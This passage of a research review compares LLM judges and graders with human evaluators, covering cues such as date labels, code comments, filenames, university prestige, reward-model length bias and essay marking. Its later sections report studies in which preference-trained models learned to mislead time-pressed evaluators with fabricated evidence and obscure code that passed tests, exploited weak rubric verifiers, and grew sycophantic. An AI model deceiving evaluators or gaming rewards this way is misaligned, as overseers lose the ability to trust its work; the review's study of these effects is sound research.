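The judges almost never mentioned the labels when they explained their choices. *The Judge Who Never Admits* extends the test to six models and measures both how much the labels shift verdicts and how often the explanations mention them. Moving the "2025" label from one factual answer to the other changed how often GPT-4o picked the first answer by 30 percentage points, yet GPT-4o never cited the date. When Claude 3 Haiku judged creative writing, the shift was 71 points, and it never mentioned the label either. Two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B, mentioned the date in about half of their explanations of factual verdicts, but their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points.

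A date could be reasonable evidence about a factual answer, since an explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, but using it to judge a short story is harder to defend. No people judged the labelled answers, so it is unknown whether the AI judges inherited these habits. People also explain their judgements badly, and a human reviewer swayed by a famous name would probably not say so in the review.

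Xu and colleagues looked for such influences inside the judge instead of in its explanations. They used seven kinds of cue, including claims that most earlier reviewers had liked an answer or that someone had carefully revised it. In three open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, each kind of cue shifted the model's internal activity in its own characteristic direction. Adding that shift while the model read an unaltered answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it while the model read an answer with the cue restored the original score. Random shifts of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. A simple predictor based on these directions also predicted when a cue would lower the score, on three sets of questions that were not used to build it. Its AUC was 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a predictor that used only the text (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Hidden reliance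 on a cue can therefore be detected, at least in models whose internals are open, but this method doesn't show whether the cue's influence came from human judgements.

Computer code is a useful test case because researchers can check the target quality directly by testing whether a program solves the problem. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took 200 correct and 200 incorrect contest solutions in each of five programming languages and asked eight LLMs whether each program worked. They then added comments, renamed variables or inserted functions that the program never used. They expected comments to matter partly because earlier research had shown that made-up citations can sway LLM judges of ordinary text.

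Putting "correct code" at the top of Python programs made GPT-4o more lenient. It accepted 92.2% of working programs, up from 84.7%, but recognised only 51.0% of faulty ones, down from 63.1%. A comment that misdescribed the task had the opposite effect, lowering GPT-4o's accuracy on working Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%. Replacing variable names with random strings of 24 letters made Gemini-2.0-Flash more lenient toward Python code, as if obscure names indicated sophistication. A comment crediting an expert had a smaller effect, usually a few points.

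Most of these changes shifted the judge's threshold for passing a program but barely affected its ability to tell good programs from bad ones. With equal numbers of each, GPT-4o's accuracy on Python fell only from 73.9% to 71.6% when every program included a comment that it was correct. The harm would be greater if only some programmers added the comment, because a faulty program with it could pass while a working one without it failed. Human reviewers might also trust a misleading comment. Moon and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with the programs' known correctness, so we know that the verdicts got worse but not whether people would have made the same mistakes.

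### Preference for one's own work

An LLM that prefers its own text could be responding to the prose or to a label naming the author. To separate the two, Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon rate four of his own unpublished texts, including an exam answer and an overview of junior chess in Wales. The models rated each text from 0 to 10 under six filenames, such as "Document_from_Claude", in 10,944 separate requests.

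The filename changed the scores, but the judges did not consistently favour their own family. Compared with labels naming rival models, a judge's own label lowered scores by an average of 0.04 points with GPT and 0.10 with Claude, and raised them by 0.05 with Gemini. Effects on single texts could be much larger. Claude gave the exam answer 0.75 points more under its own label than under its rivals' labels, but gave a book extract 0.56 points less. Popov's second experiment, on 90 texts written by LLMs, did find some preference for a judge's own writing. The prose therefore seems to produce a self-preference that the label alone does not.

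Soumik's results on Gemini and Claude answers were also mixed, with some judges preferring the other company's model. Such comparisons can't isolate self-preference, because one model may have written the better answer. Howell and colleagues cite research on a similar bias in people, homophily, which is the tendency of reviewers to favour authors who resemble them. But an author's background is a different cue from the statistical familiarity of a text, and nobody has tested both in the same experiment.

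The evidence on style, labels and self-preference can be sorted as follows.

| Feature | Evidence from people | Evidence from LLM judges | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | Crowd workers and experts favoured it | Three of Soumik's five judges favoured filler | Shared by some models |
| Markdown layout | Weak preference at most, from two annotators | Strong preference in four of five models | Probably amplified |
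| Bad grammar, relative to false facts | Minor for experts, comparable for crowd workers | Slightly worse than false facts for GPT-4 and Claude-1 | Shared with the crowd, amplified relative to experts |
| Place in the pair | Experts leaned toward the second answer | Older models leaned toward the first, newer ones show little overall lean | Machine-only in its direction |
| Labels for source or date | None on the same answers | Large shifts in several models | Unknown |
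| Code comments and variable names | None on the same programs | Shifts in leniency | Unknown |
| The judge's own prose | Only a loose parallel in homophily | Some preference | Machine-only, provisionally |

### The author's university

Prestige is the best candidate for an inherited proxy, because researchers have randomized it for both human and AI evaluators. Howell and colleagues collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o-mini between December 2024 and February 2025. They combined each of ten recent *PNAS* articles with 40 invented authors and four universities, and ran every combination 50 times on each of five prompts, some of which had the model act as an editor and others as a reviewer. The high-prestige universities were Harvard and Stanford, and the low-prestige ones were Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus.

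A low-prestige university reduced the editor's quality score by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. The editor's penalty appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences (0.5%, 1.1% and 1.7%), and all three results remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The evidence that a low-prestige university increased rejections is weaker, because the reviewer recommended rejection in 7.2% of cases instead of 6.7%, a barely significant difference, and no effect within a single field remained significant after correction. However, the amount by which women's rejection rate exceeded men's was 1.6 percentage points higher at low-prestige universities than at high-prestige ones, and this result remained significant after correction.

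These effects are small, perhaps because the papers were good enough for *PNAS* and few came close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect status to matter more for borderline submissions. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of papers, 126 accepted and 126 rejected by a machine learning conference. Nine LLMs reviewed each paper with it attributed to eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities, and all nine favoured the highly ranked ones. For accepted papers, GPT-4o-mini rated the version from the higher-ranked university above the other in 15.3% of comparisons and below it in 6.2%, with ties in the rest. For Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the figures were 25.2% and 7.4%.

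The effect sometimes changed the decision to accept or reject a paper. QwQ-32B, an open model, changed 21.4% of rejections to acceptances when the papers listed a highly ranked university and 17.5% when they listed a lower-ranked one. Judges also gave higher ratings to senior researchers than to undergraduates, and to authors with 100 papers at leading venues than to authors with none. A few reviews gave status as a reason, including one that called the authors' Carnegie Mellon affiliation a good sign.

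Macharla Vasu and colleagues also report what they call hidden bias, which shows up more in a model's "soft" ratings than in its "hard" ones. A hard rating is the whole number the model outputs. A soft rating averages all possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. If a model gives a 60% probability to a rating of 6 and 40% to a 7, the hard rating is 6 and the soft rating is 6.4. Ministral 8B favoured the stronger university in 4.3% of comparisons using hard ratings but 68.6% of those using soft ratings. The researchers interpret this as a sign that later training masks a preference without removing it.

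Much of that increase comes from breaking ties. Soft ratings have decimals, so two versions of a paper rarely get the same one. Excluding ties, the stronger university won 74% of Ministral's hard comparisons and 72% of its soft ones. Soft ratings do show a slight tilt toward prestige even where the hard ratings match. But a win rate doesn't measure the tilt's size, so the figures do not establish that the model's hidden preference is stronger than its visible one.

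### What happens when human reviewers cannot see the name

Blinding trials are the human version of these experiments. In Blank's experiment at the *American Economic Review*, published in 1991, the journal randomly assigned papers to reviewers who saw the author's name or to reviewers who did not. According to Howell and colleagues' summary, acceptance rates fell under blind review for authors from top-ranked institutions. According to Blank's own abstract, they fell for authors at near-top universities and outside academia, while authors at the very top and at low-ranked institutions were largely unaffected.

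The machine learning conference ICLR began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) compares reviews of 5,027 submissions and finds that the scores of the most prestigious authors fell after the change. ICLR did not randomize the change, so other changes between those years could have contributed. Papers rejected after the change received fewer citations than those rejected before it, which may mean that reviewers became better at spotting weak work, although citations are themselves a proxy for quality.

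People and LLMs therefore both reward prestige. Howell and colleagues did not have people review the same papers, so we don't yet know whether LLMs amplify this bias.

Naming an author can also move human and AI reviewers in opposite directions, which simple inheritance would not predict. In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, human reviewers were harsher on the paper when it named the little-known junior author than when it was anonymous. GPT-4o-mini was more favourable when it saw any author. When Howell and colleagues revealed the author, its editor scores rose by about 1.3% and its rejections fell by 1.7 points. These gains were larger than the estimated penalty for a low-prestige university, which suggests that a paper from Bridgewater State still did slightly better than the same paper with no author. The model may have treated a missing author as a defect.

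Whether any of this is unfair is disputed. A strong laboratory may be more likely to handle its data carefully, and a reviewer who can't check the data could reasonably take that into account. Howell and colleagues answer that the content was identical in their experiment, so the university carried no information about the work. That is true of the experiment, where a computer assigned the universities at random, but nothing in the model's input indicated this. The one-feature test shows that the model relies on prestige. Whether this makes its scores less accurate on ordinary submissions depends on how well prestige predicts their quality beyond what the text reveals.

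### Feedback to pupils and over-compensation

Bias can affect a grader's comments as well as its marks. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four LLMs comment on 600 essays by American eighth-graders. The essays stayed the same, but the prompt sometimes added a sentence about the pupil, such as "The student is Black / African American" or a statement that the pupil was learning English. Pupils described as English learners received more comments on spelling and grammar and fewer on evidence and argument. Those described as Black, Hispanic, Asian or female received more praise and less criticism, and the word "love" appeared disproportionately in feedback to girls.

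The size of these shifts is hard to interpret. Tan and colleagues picked the 20 words that best distinguished the feedback to each group, then measured how much more often those words appeared in the same feedback, which guaranteed some increase. For English learners, those words rose from 4.9% to 8.7% of the words counted. The prompt also asked for feedback that addressed the pupil's needs, so some extra attention to grammar may be what a teacher would want for an English learner. It's much harder to see why a pupil's race should change the advice. Names without a description had smaller and less consistent effects.

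AI graders may also inherit excessive praise. Tan and colleagues cite research in which teachers, especially white teachers, praised minority pupils too much and held back useful criticism for fear of appearing racist. A grader trained on such feedback would disadvantage the pupils it appears to favour, because they would learn less about how to improve. A test of scores alone could miss this harm or even count it as generosity.

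Some graders also score women or minority groups more favourably. Researchers often call this over-compensation and attribute it to training against social bias. On accepted papers credited to the University of Gondar in Ethiopia, Mistral Small rated female names higher in 10.1% of comparisons and male names higher in 5.1%. Gemini tended to favour male names on rejected papers credited to the same university. Howell and colleagues found race and gender effects of at most 0.3% across their main outcomes, and they cite a hiring study in which recent models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates.

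Training against bias is a plausible cause of the tilt toward women, but none of these experiments compared the same model before and after such training. The soft ratings offer a partial check, because they should tend to reveal a preference for men that training had merely covered up. Macharla Vasu and colleagues report 28 soft comparisons of male and female names across seven models, and female names came out ahead in 17. The tilt toward women in these models was therefore not confined to the final number.

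Popov's results suggest another reason to be cautious about average effects. Overall, Gemini 4 Argon scored documents "from Chen" only 0.05 points lower than documents "from Sergey", but it gave Chen 0.24 points more for the exam answer and 0.35 points less for the book extract. An audit that reported only the average would have missed these larger differences.

### What older models can say about current ones

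Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced. The version of GPT-4o-mini that Howell and colleagues tested dates from July 2024, and the newest of the nine models in the university study came out in early 2025. Sparks (2026) notes in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race* that the essay study also left out the newest models, although the ones it tested were common in educational software.

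The preference for the first answer that Wu and Aji saw in 2023 had nearly disappeared in Soumik's controlled test, and the once-general preference for longer answers varied by model. Sensitivity to labels has lasted longer. In Popov's first experiment, run on October 27, 2026, all three judges still changed their scores when only the filename changed. However, the average effects were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 points, and their direction depended on the judge. Labels naming an LLM lowered scores from GPT and Gemini and raised them from Claude.

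The way a text reaches the model can change how a label affects the score. When Popov included the exam answer in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored it 4.25 with its own label and 3.56 with none. When he uploaded the text as a file through a different interface, the model scored it 4.49 with the label and 4.77 without.

The preference for prestigious universities is more likely to persist, because models from several developers shared it and it probably comes from text that praises famous institutions, which is still widely used. Popov did not test universities, and the older results don't show whether current models still have the bias. Repeating the test on models would be cheap, since his 10,944 requests cost about $36. Recruiting human reviewers to judge the same papers under the same names would cost far more, but without them the new result would again have no human baseline.

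## Experiments that train machines on human ratings or on outcomes

Training experiments can help show where a grader's reliance on a feature came from, because the researchers know what target the grader was trained to predict. In most of these experiments the target is a set of human ratings, but in a few it is an outcome, such as the pain a patient reports.

### Predicting reviewers' decisions from surface features

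Checco, Bracciale and colleagues (2021), in *AI-assisted peer review*, trained a small neural network on past review decisions for about 3,300 papers submitted to a wireless communications conference in 2018 and to ICLR in 2018 and 2019. The network received word frequencies, readability scores and simple measures of format such as page count and file size, which capture little of what a careful reviewer would look for. It did not see the authors' names or affiliations, and it could not follow an argument.

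For the wireless conference, the network correctly predicted acceptance or rejection for 74% of papers it had not seen before, compared with 52% for always predicting rejection. For ICLR, it predicted the average review score with a mean error of 0.79 points out of 10, a modest improvement on the 0.96 from giving every paper the median score. Checco and colleagues found no useful link between a paper's content and ICLR's final decision to accept it.

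Readability, text length and page count were among the inputs that most strongly activated the network's first layer. So were words such as "efficient" and "deployed" for the wireless papers, and "github" and "gpu" for ICLR, which may reflect a paper's topic or methods more than its style. The accuracy figures are based on all these inputs together, so they don't show how well layout alone would predict a decision. The same feature could raise one paper's predicted score and lower another's. In an early version of the network, certain first names counted in a paper's favor, which Checco and colleagues attributed to overfitting, meaning the network had learned chance patterns in the training papers.

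They offer two explanations for the network's success. Badly presented papers may also contain worse research, which would make presentation a useful sign of quality, or a bad first impression may prejudice reviewers against the rest of the paper. Either would produce the same correlation. A network given only surface features will rely on them even if the reviewers checked every proof, just as the word-counting machine in the worked example relied on length. The experiment therefore shows that surface features predict review decisions, but not that reviewers used them.

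### Strong models with weak supervisors

A more capable learner might ignore some of its teachers' mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model in place of the fallible human. They trained a larger model on the small model's labels and calculated

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is a level of performance and the ceiling is that of the larger model after training on correct labels. A result of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that the bad labels did no harm. When GPT-4 learned language tasks from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which dates from 2019, it typically recovered about half of the gap. With an extra term in training that encouraged it to trust its own confident answers, it recovered nearly 80%.

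The results were much worse for reward models, which are closer to AI graders. When the larger model learned to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, it usually recovered no more than about a tenth of the gap.

It is also unclear how well the small model's mistakes represent human ones. Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easier for a strong model to copy, because its training text is full of human judgements.

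Later work found that preference training is especially vulnerable to poor supervision. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) used small models and people under time pressure as unreliable supervisors. Training on these supervisors' demonstrations still helped, but adding a common form of preference training brought no further improvement. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying dilemma: a penalty strong enough to stop the model from exploiting bad feedback also stops it from changing enough to correct errors it learned earlier.

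### How a slight preference for length grows

Human preferences lean only slightly toward longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test from *Inverse constitutional AI* (Findeis and colleagues, 2025) in which an LLM's only rule was to prefer the longer answer. Its choices matched 57.1% of human votes in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% of human choices in PRISM, another collection of human preferences, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

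Part of this preference for length is reasonable. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief, vague one, and that users sometimes ask for detail. A correction that removes the entire effect of length would therefore also remove some information about quality.

Optimization can turn the slight preference for longer answers into a strong one. Suppose a reward model scores answers only by length and fits the 57.1% figure exactly. It would score the longer of two answers 0.29 higher. By the same calculation as for raters under strain, a chatbot that initially gives the long and short answers equally often would give the long one about 95% of the time after optimization at β = 10.

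*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 chatbot outputs with a reward model trained on a preference dataset and found a strong correlation between score and length. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) compared rewards before and after training for answers of similar length. In two of its three datasets, these rewards rose little, so most of the overall gain came from writing longer answers. Human annotators had labelled one of these datasets, WebGPT.

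That paper also balanced the preference data so that length was less predictive of which answer people preferred. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, the WebGPT reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. This suggests that the model had learned little about quality except length. But when Bu and colleagues (2025) balanced the same dataset in the same way, accuracy fell by only 3.2 points.

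Combining several reward models does not solve the problem either. Lamparth and colleagues report that in *Helping or herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024), this method improved the chatbot's answers, but the chatbot still wrote longer summaries. The theory predicts this result when every model in the group has learned the same preference.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that reward models often favour certain features of an answer more strongly than the people they stand in for do. The paper collected three human judgements per example and used the majority vote. The preference models it tested leaned toward length, visible structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, and they often disagreed with the human majority. Training the models on extra pairs of answers built to counter these preferences reduced the mismatch.

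Models can learn sycophancy from human preference ratings or from other training. Lamparth and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. They also cite an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in which training on warmer conversations, without any preference ratings, made five models about 40% more likely to affirm users' false beliefs.

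### What happened when researchers penalised length

An obvious remedy is to subtract points for long answers. Lamparth and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with the reward

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

where tokens are words or pieces of words and λ sets the size of the penalty. They trained the model four times at each of three settings.

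| | Before this training | No penalty (λ = 0) | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of answer, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence stated on the trivia questions | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

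The strongest penalty shortened answers and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged, but the model got more trivia questions wrong. Its stated confidence also rose slightly and became a worse guide to whether it was right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, which suggests the penalty caused them. A developer who checked only answer length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the penalty a success.

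Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to the extra words that hedging requires. Earlier studies found that reward models give higher scores to answers that express more confidence. Human raters in preference datasets are also biased against expressions of uncertainty. A length penalty further rewards the model for dropping hedges, so suppressing one human proxy, length, could strengthen another, confidence.

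The experiment is good evidence that penalising length can do harm, but weaker evidence that the model made up for shorter answers by expressing more confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not directly measure whether the reward for confidence had more influence after the penalty. They also used only one reward model and one starting model, and the 95% confidence interval for trivia accuracy at the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

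In the training experiment, sycophancy, measured as whether the model abandons a correct answer under pressure, did not change significantly. The experiment did not test whether the model endorses users' behaviour, which a length penalty could still favour. In 14,375 replies to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the user's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest.

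Other models may respond differently to a length penalty. Miao and colleagues (2025) applied one to three larger models and reported overly cautious refusals, but they showed this with examples and did not measure it against training without the penalty.

### Why benchmarks can miss the new bias

Developers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of existing answers. They then use it to train a chatbot, which writes new answers on which the reward model may behave differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such benchmark can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or removes something useful, even if developers know the true quality of every answer in it. They prove this by constructing four starting models that share identical benchmark data but produce different outcomes after training.

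They also retested a published correction that estimates the effect of length on a reward model's score and subtracts it. Across all answers to a set of general questions, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But a system that picks the best of 64 answers compares only answers to the same question, and among those the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Three of the five reward models had switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones.

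The correction did little practical damage in most cases. On maths problems, the share of correct choices fell from 71.5% to 67.9% for one reward model and changed by at most 0.6 points for the other four. A second method removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activity. It weakened the correlation within general questions for all five models and improved the chosen answers for four of them. Fein and Lamparth helped to develop that method, so an independent test would be useful.

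Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such corrections. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it to another feature. Twelve showed that the trained model gave better answers, but did not report how all the other suspect features had changed.

### Learning to exploit the evaluator's mistakes

Besides exploiting visible features such as length, a model can learn more complicated ways to look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to programming problems and to questions about long passages. People approved more of the answers after the model had preference training, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and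 18 points on the programming problems.

The models learned to defend wrong answers with fabricated or cherry-picked evidence. They also wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Supporting evidence and passed tests are usually reasonable signs of correctness, but they became less reliable once training rewarded the models for producing them. The evaluators were short of time, so people who could check more thoroughly might have caught more errors.

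*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect when an LLM did the checking. For each question, an LLM verifier decided whether the answer met each criterion in a rubric. The reward was the share of criteria met, weighted by importance. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model against either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, then had three leading LLMs check the verdicts.

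At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the criteria the model had just begun to receive credit for. With the weak verifier, the three checkers unanimously rejected 39% of this new credit on medical questions early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger verifier, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger verifier kept improving.

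Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit for meeting only part of a requirement, treated unstated claims as stated, or accepted material that was only related to the topic. The checkers can also be wrong, but they agreed with human graders about as well as people agree with each other on similar tasks.

A stronger verifier could not make up for omissions in the rubrics. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria for avoiding undesirable content carried the rest. After training with the stronger verifier, LLM judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The judges without the rubric rated the trained model higher only for completeness, by 1.07 points on a 7-point scale, and lower for factual correctness, conciseness,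 relevance and overall quality. These results come from a single training run, and Mahmoud and colleagues say they have only correlational evidence that the rubric's composition caused the problem.

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) found a similar imbalance and tested a remedy. A standard rubric reward raised the share of presence criteria that answers met by 15.0 percentage points but lowered the share of absence criteria met by 3.2 points. A reward that also counted precision raised the share of absence criteria met by 5.7 points and kept almost all of the gain on presence criteria. The bias toward saying more can therefore come from how a checklist assigns points, even if no human rater prefers long answers.

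### Two medical experiments with different targets

Training a machine on an outcome instead of human ratings avoids the raters' habits, but the outcome can have problems too. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helped US hospitals choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need, and it did not use race as an input.

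Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. At the score that led to automatic selection for the programme, they had 26.3% more chronic illnesses. The hospitals spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on an equally ill white patient, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The algorithm learned this difference from the cost records. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

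They also trained new models on the same patients' data and varied only the target, so any difference in the results came from that choice. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

In the second case, training on a new target revealed something that human grades had missed. Doctors grade the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays, but Black patients tend to report more pain than white patients with the same grade. The cause might lie outside the knee, such as stress, or the grades might overlook some of the damage. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict patients' pain reports from the X-rays.

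The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's predictions for 43%. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes or less education. This suggests that the X-rays contained signs of painful damage that the standard grades did not record. Training a network to reproduce the grades would not have rewarded it for detecting those signs. The improvement also depended on a racially and socially diverse training set, so changing the training target was not enough on its own.

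### When a new target removes a proxy

The worked example helps to explain why one of these targets caused a bias and the other reduced one. In that example, the machine learned to reward length because the human markers did. Training it on an outcome instead removes that reward if length doesn't affect the outcome, but the machine's scores will then reflect whatever else does.

Medical cost partly reflects access to care. The number of chronic conditions is a better target, but a condition appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so poor access could still make patients look healthier than they are. Leaving race out of the inputs did not help, because the remaining data still predicted how much the hospitals would spend.

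Reported pain is not a pure measure of joint damage either, since stress or pain elsewhere in the body can affect it. But Pierson and colleagues' network received only an X-ray of the knee, and many of those other influences don't show up on an X-ray. Limited inputs can therefore keep a machine from learning an unwanted part of its target. They can also force it to rely on surface features, as Checco and colleagues' network would have had to do whatever its target.

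The experiments also differ in whether the thing being evaluated can adapt. A knee does not change to suit the network that examines it, so a better training target can keep working, whereas a chatbot in training changes its answers in whatever direction earns more reward. The stronger verifier in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment greatly reduced false credit, but the model still learned to give fuller answers at the expense of qualities that the rubric hardly rewarded. Models can also adapt to outcomes such as passing a test, as Wen and colleagues' models did when they learned to write incorrect programs that passed.

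Training an AI grader of essays or research on a new target is most likely to help when the target is unaffected by the proxies human graders relied on and the grader has evidence of the quality itself. Few such targets are available. Later citations are easy to record for research papers, but they may also depend on an author's fame. A grader trained on them could lose the reviewers' preference for a polished layout but learn to favour well-known authors.

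## How machine and human marks compare on student essays

Essay marking has the longest record of fitting machines to human marks. Ellis Page started Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), he called the qualities that interest a human judge "trins" and the things a computer could count in their place "proxes". For example, his prox for apt word choice was the share of uncommon words.

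The first program counted 30 proxes in 272 essays by high-school pupils. At least four teachers had judged each essay, and a regression found the weights that best predicted their judgements. Average word length correlated 0.51 with the teachers' marks, the number of commas 0.34 and essay length 0.32. All 30 proxes together reached 0.71. In another test, the computer fitted its weights to 138 essays and graded a different 138. Page then printed the correlations among four teachers and the computer without identifying the computer. The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and he considered the five judges indistinguishable.

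Because the program largely ignored the order of an essay's sentences, shuffling them would have left almost all of its counts, and therefore the mark, unchanged. It could agree with teachers about as well as they agreed with each other without analyzing the essays' arguments.

Thirty-two English teachers rated 256 essays for creativity and four other traits, because critics expected the computer to fail on creativity. After correcting for the unreliability of the teachers' ratings, the computer's predictions correlated 0.78 with the ratings for creativity and 0.69 for mechanics. Creative pupils may use longer and rarer words, but the teachers may also have inferred creativity from vocabulary. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the teachers' judgements were its only measure of quality.

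Page was still refining the method three decades later, on essays from an exam that 33 states used to license teachers. Education Week (1995) explained the idea by noting that raters tend to give higher scores to longer essays. This kind of scoring engine inherits proxies such as length by design.

### Psychology essays at three British universities

An LLM judge has no such weights fitted to markers' habits. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* (2026), from a project led at the University of Cambridge, compared marks from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash with the official marks on 761 psychology essays by 125 students. Two project members, Corsi and Abo-Tabik, also worked on the study of British student assignments described earlier, which probably used the same essays.

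The researchers tried 27 prompts on each model. The prompts varied in how much of the rubric they included, what information they gave about the usual distribution of marks, and whether they required the model to reason in steps. The researchers used a fifth of the essays to choose the best prompt for each model, then combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models. The results cover all 761 essays, including those used to choose the prompts, so they may make the models look slightly better than they are.

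| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 133 | 172 | 456 |
| Type of work | Invigilated exams | Exams and coursework | Coursework |
| Same degree class as the human mark | 63% | 53% | 35% |
| Average difference, in marks out of 100 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Weighted by the number of essays, the machines chose the same degree class (first, upper second, lower second, third or fail) as the human markers 44% of the time. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the researchers suspect that the universities differ because Cambridge had the narrowest range of marks and Manchester Metropolitan the widest. That could explain the differences in degree-class agreement, since a grader that gives middling marks will often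 match the human class where most essays are middling. It doesn't explain why Cambridge had the highest correlation, because a narrow range normally lowers a correlation. Exam essays may be easier to rank than coursework, or the Cambridge markers may have been more consistent.

All three models compressed the marks. On average, they gave several points less to essays that people had marked at 75, and several points more to essays that people had marked at 50. OpRaise's compression score compares the spread of machine marks with the spread of human marks, and a score of 1 means the spreads are equal. Scores ranged from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham. Prompts that warned the models about this tendency did not remove it.

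The models' marks were also more closely related to language than human marks were. Machine marks tended to be higher for essays that were longer, had a wider vocabulary, and used more complex sentences and more words that link ideas. Vocabulary range was the most robust predictor of the combined mark, with a small-to-medium effect that came more from Gemini and Claude than from GPT. OpRaise calls the relationships between these features and human marks broadly negligible.

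The models agreed with each other much more than with people. Kappa exceeded 0.74 for every pair of models. At least two of the three chose the same degree class for over 99% of essays, though all three agreed on only 56%. When each model marked the same 100 essays repeatedly over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT 84%.

### How much of this is missing noise?

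Some of these differences would appear even if the machines judged exactly as an average marker does, because their marks would lack the random scatter of individual human marks. Suppose a cohort averages 60 and two human markers correlate at 0.6. Even if the second marker gave extreme marks as often as the first, essays that the first marked at 75 would average 69 from the second, and essays marked at 50 would average 54.

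If a machine gave each essay the average of the marks that human markers would give it, the spread of its marks would be the spread of a single marker's marks multiplied by the square root of the correlation between two markers. The lowest such correlation that Corsi and colleagues cite is 0.47, which gives a ratio of 0.69. Averaging alone could therefore explain Claude's ratio of 0.82 at Nottingham. It could explain Gemini's ratio at Cambridge only if human markers correlated at just 0.22, so Gemini probably does avoid extreme marks. Moderation should also have removed some noise from the official marks already, leaving less of the difference in spread for averaging to explain.

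By the same reasoning, if noise in the human marks were the only cause of disagreement between machines and people, two human markers would have to correlate at about 0.42 at Cambridge, 0.25 at Nottingham and 0.13 at Manchester Metropolitan. The Cambridge figure is close to the lowest in the literature, so the machines there may have measured nearly the same thing as the markers. The other two are implausibly low, even for essays from 87 assignments, where markers on different modules may apply different standards. Outside Cambridge, the models seem to apply a common standard for good essays that differs from the markers'.

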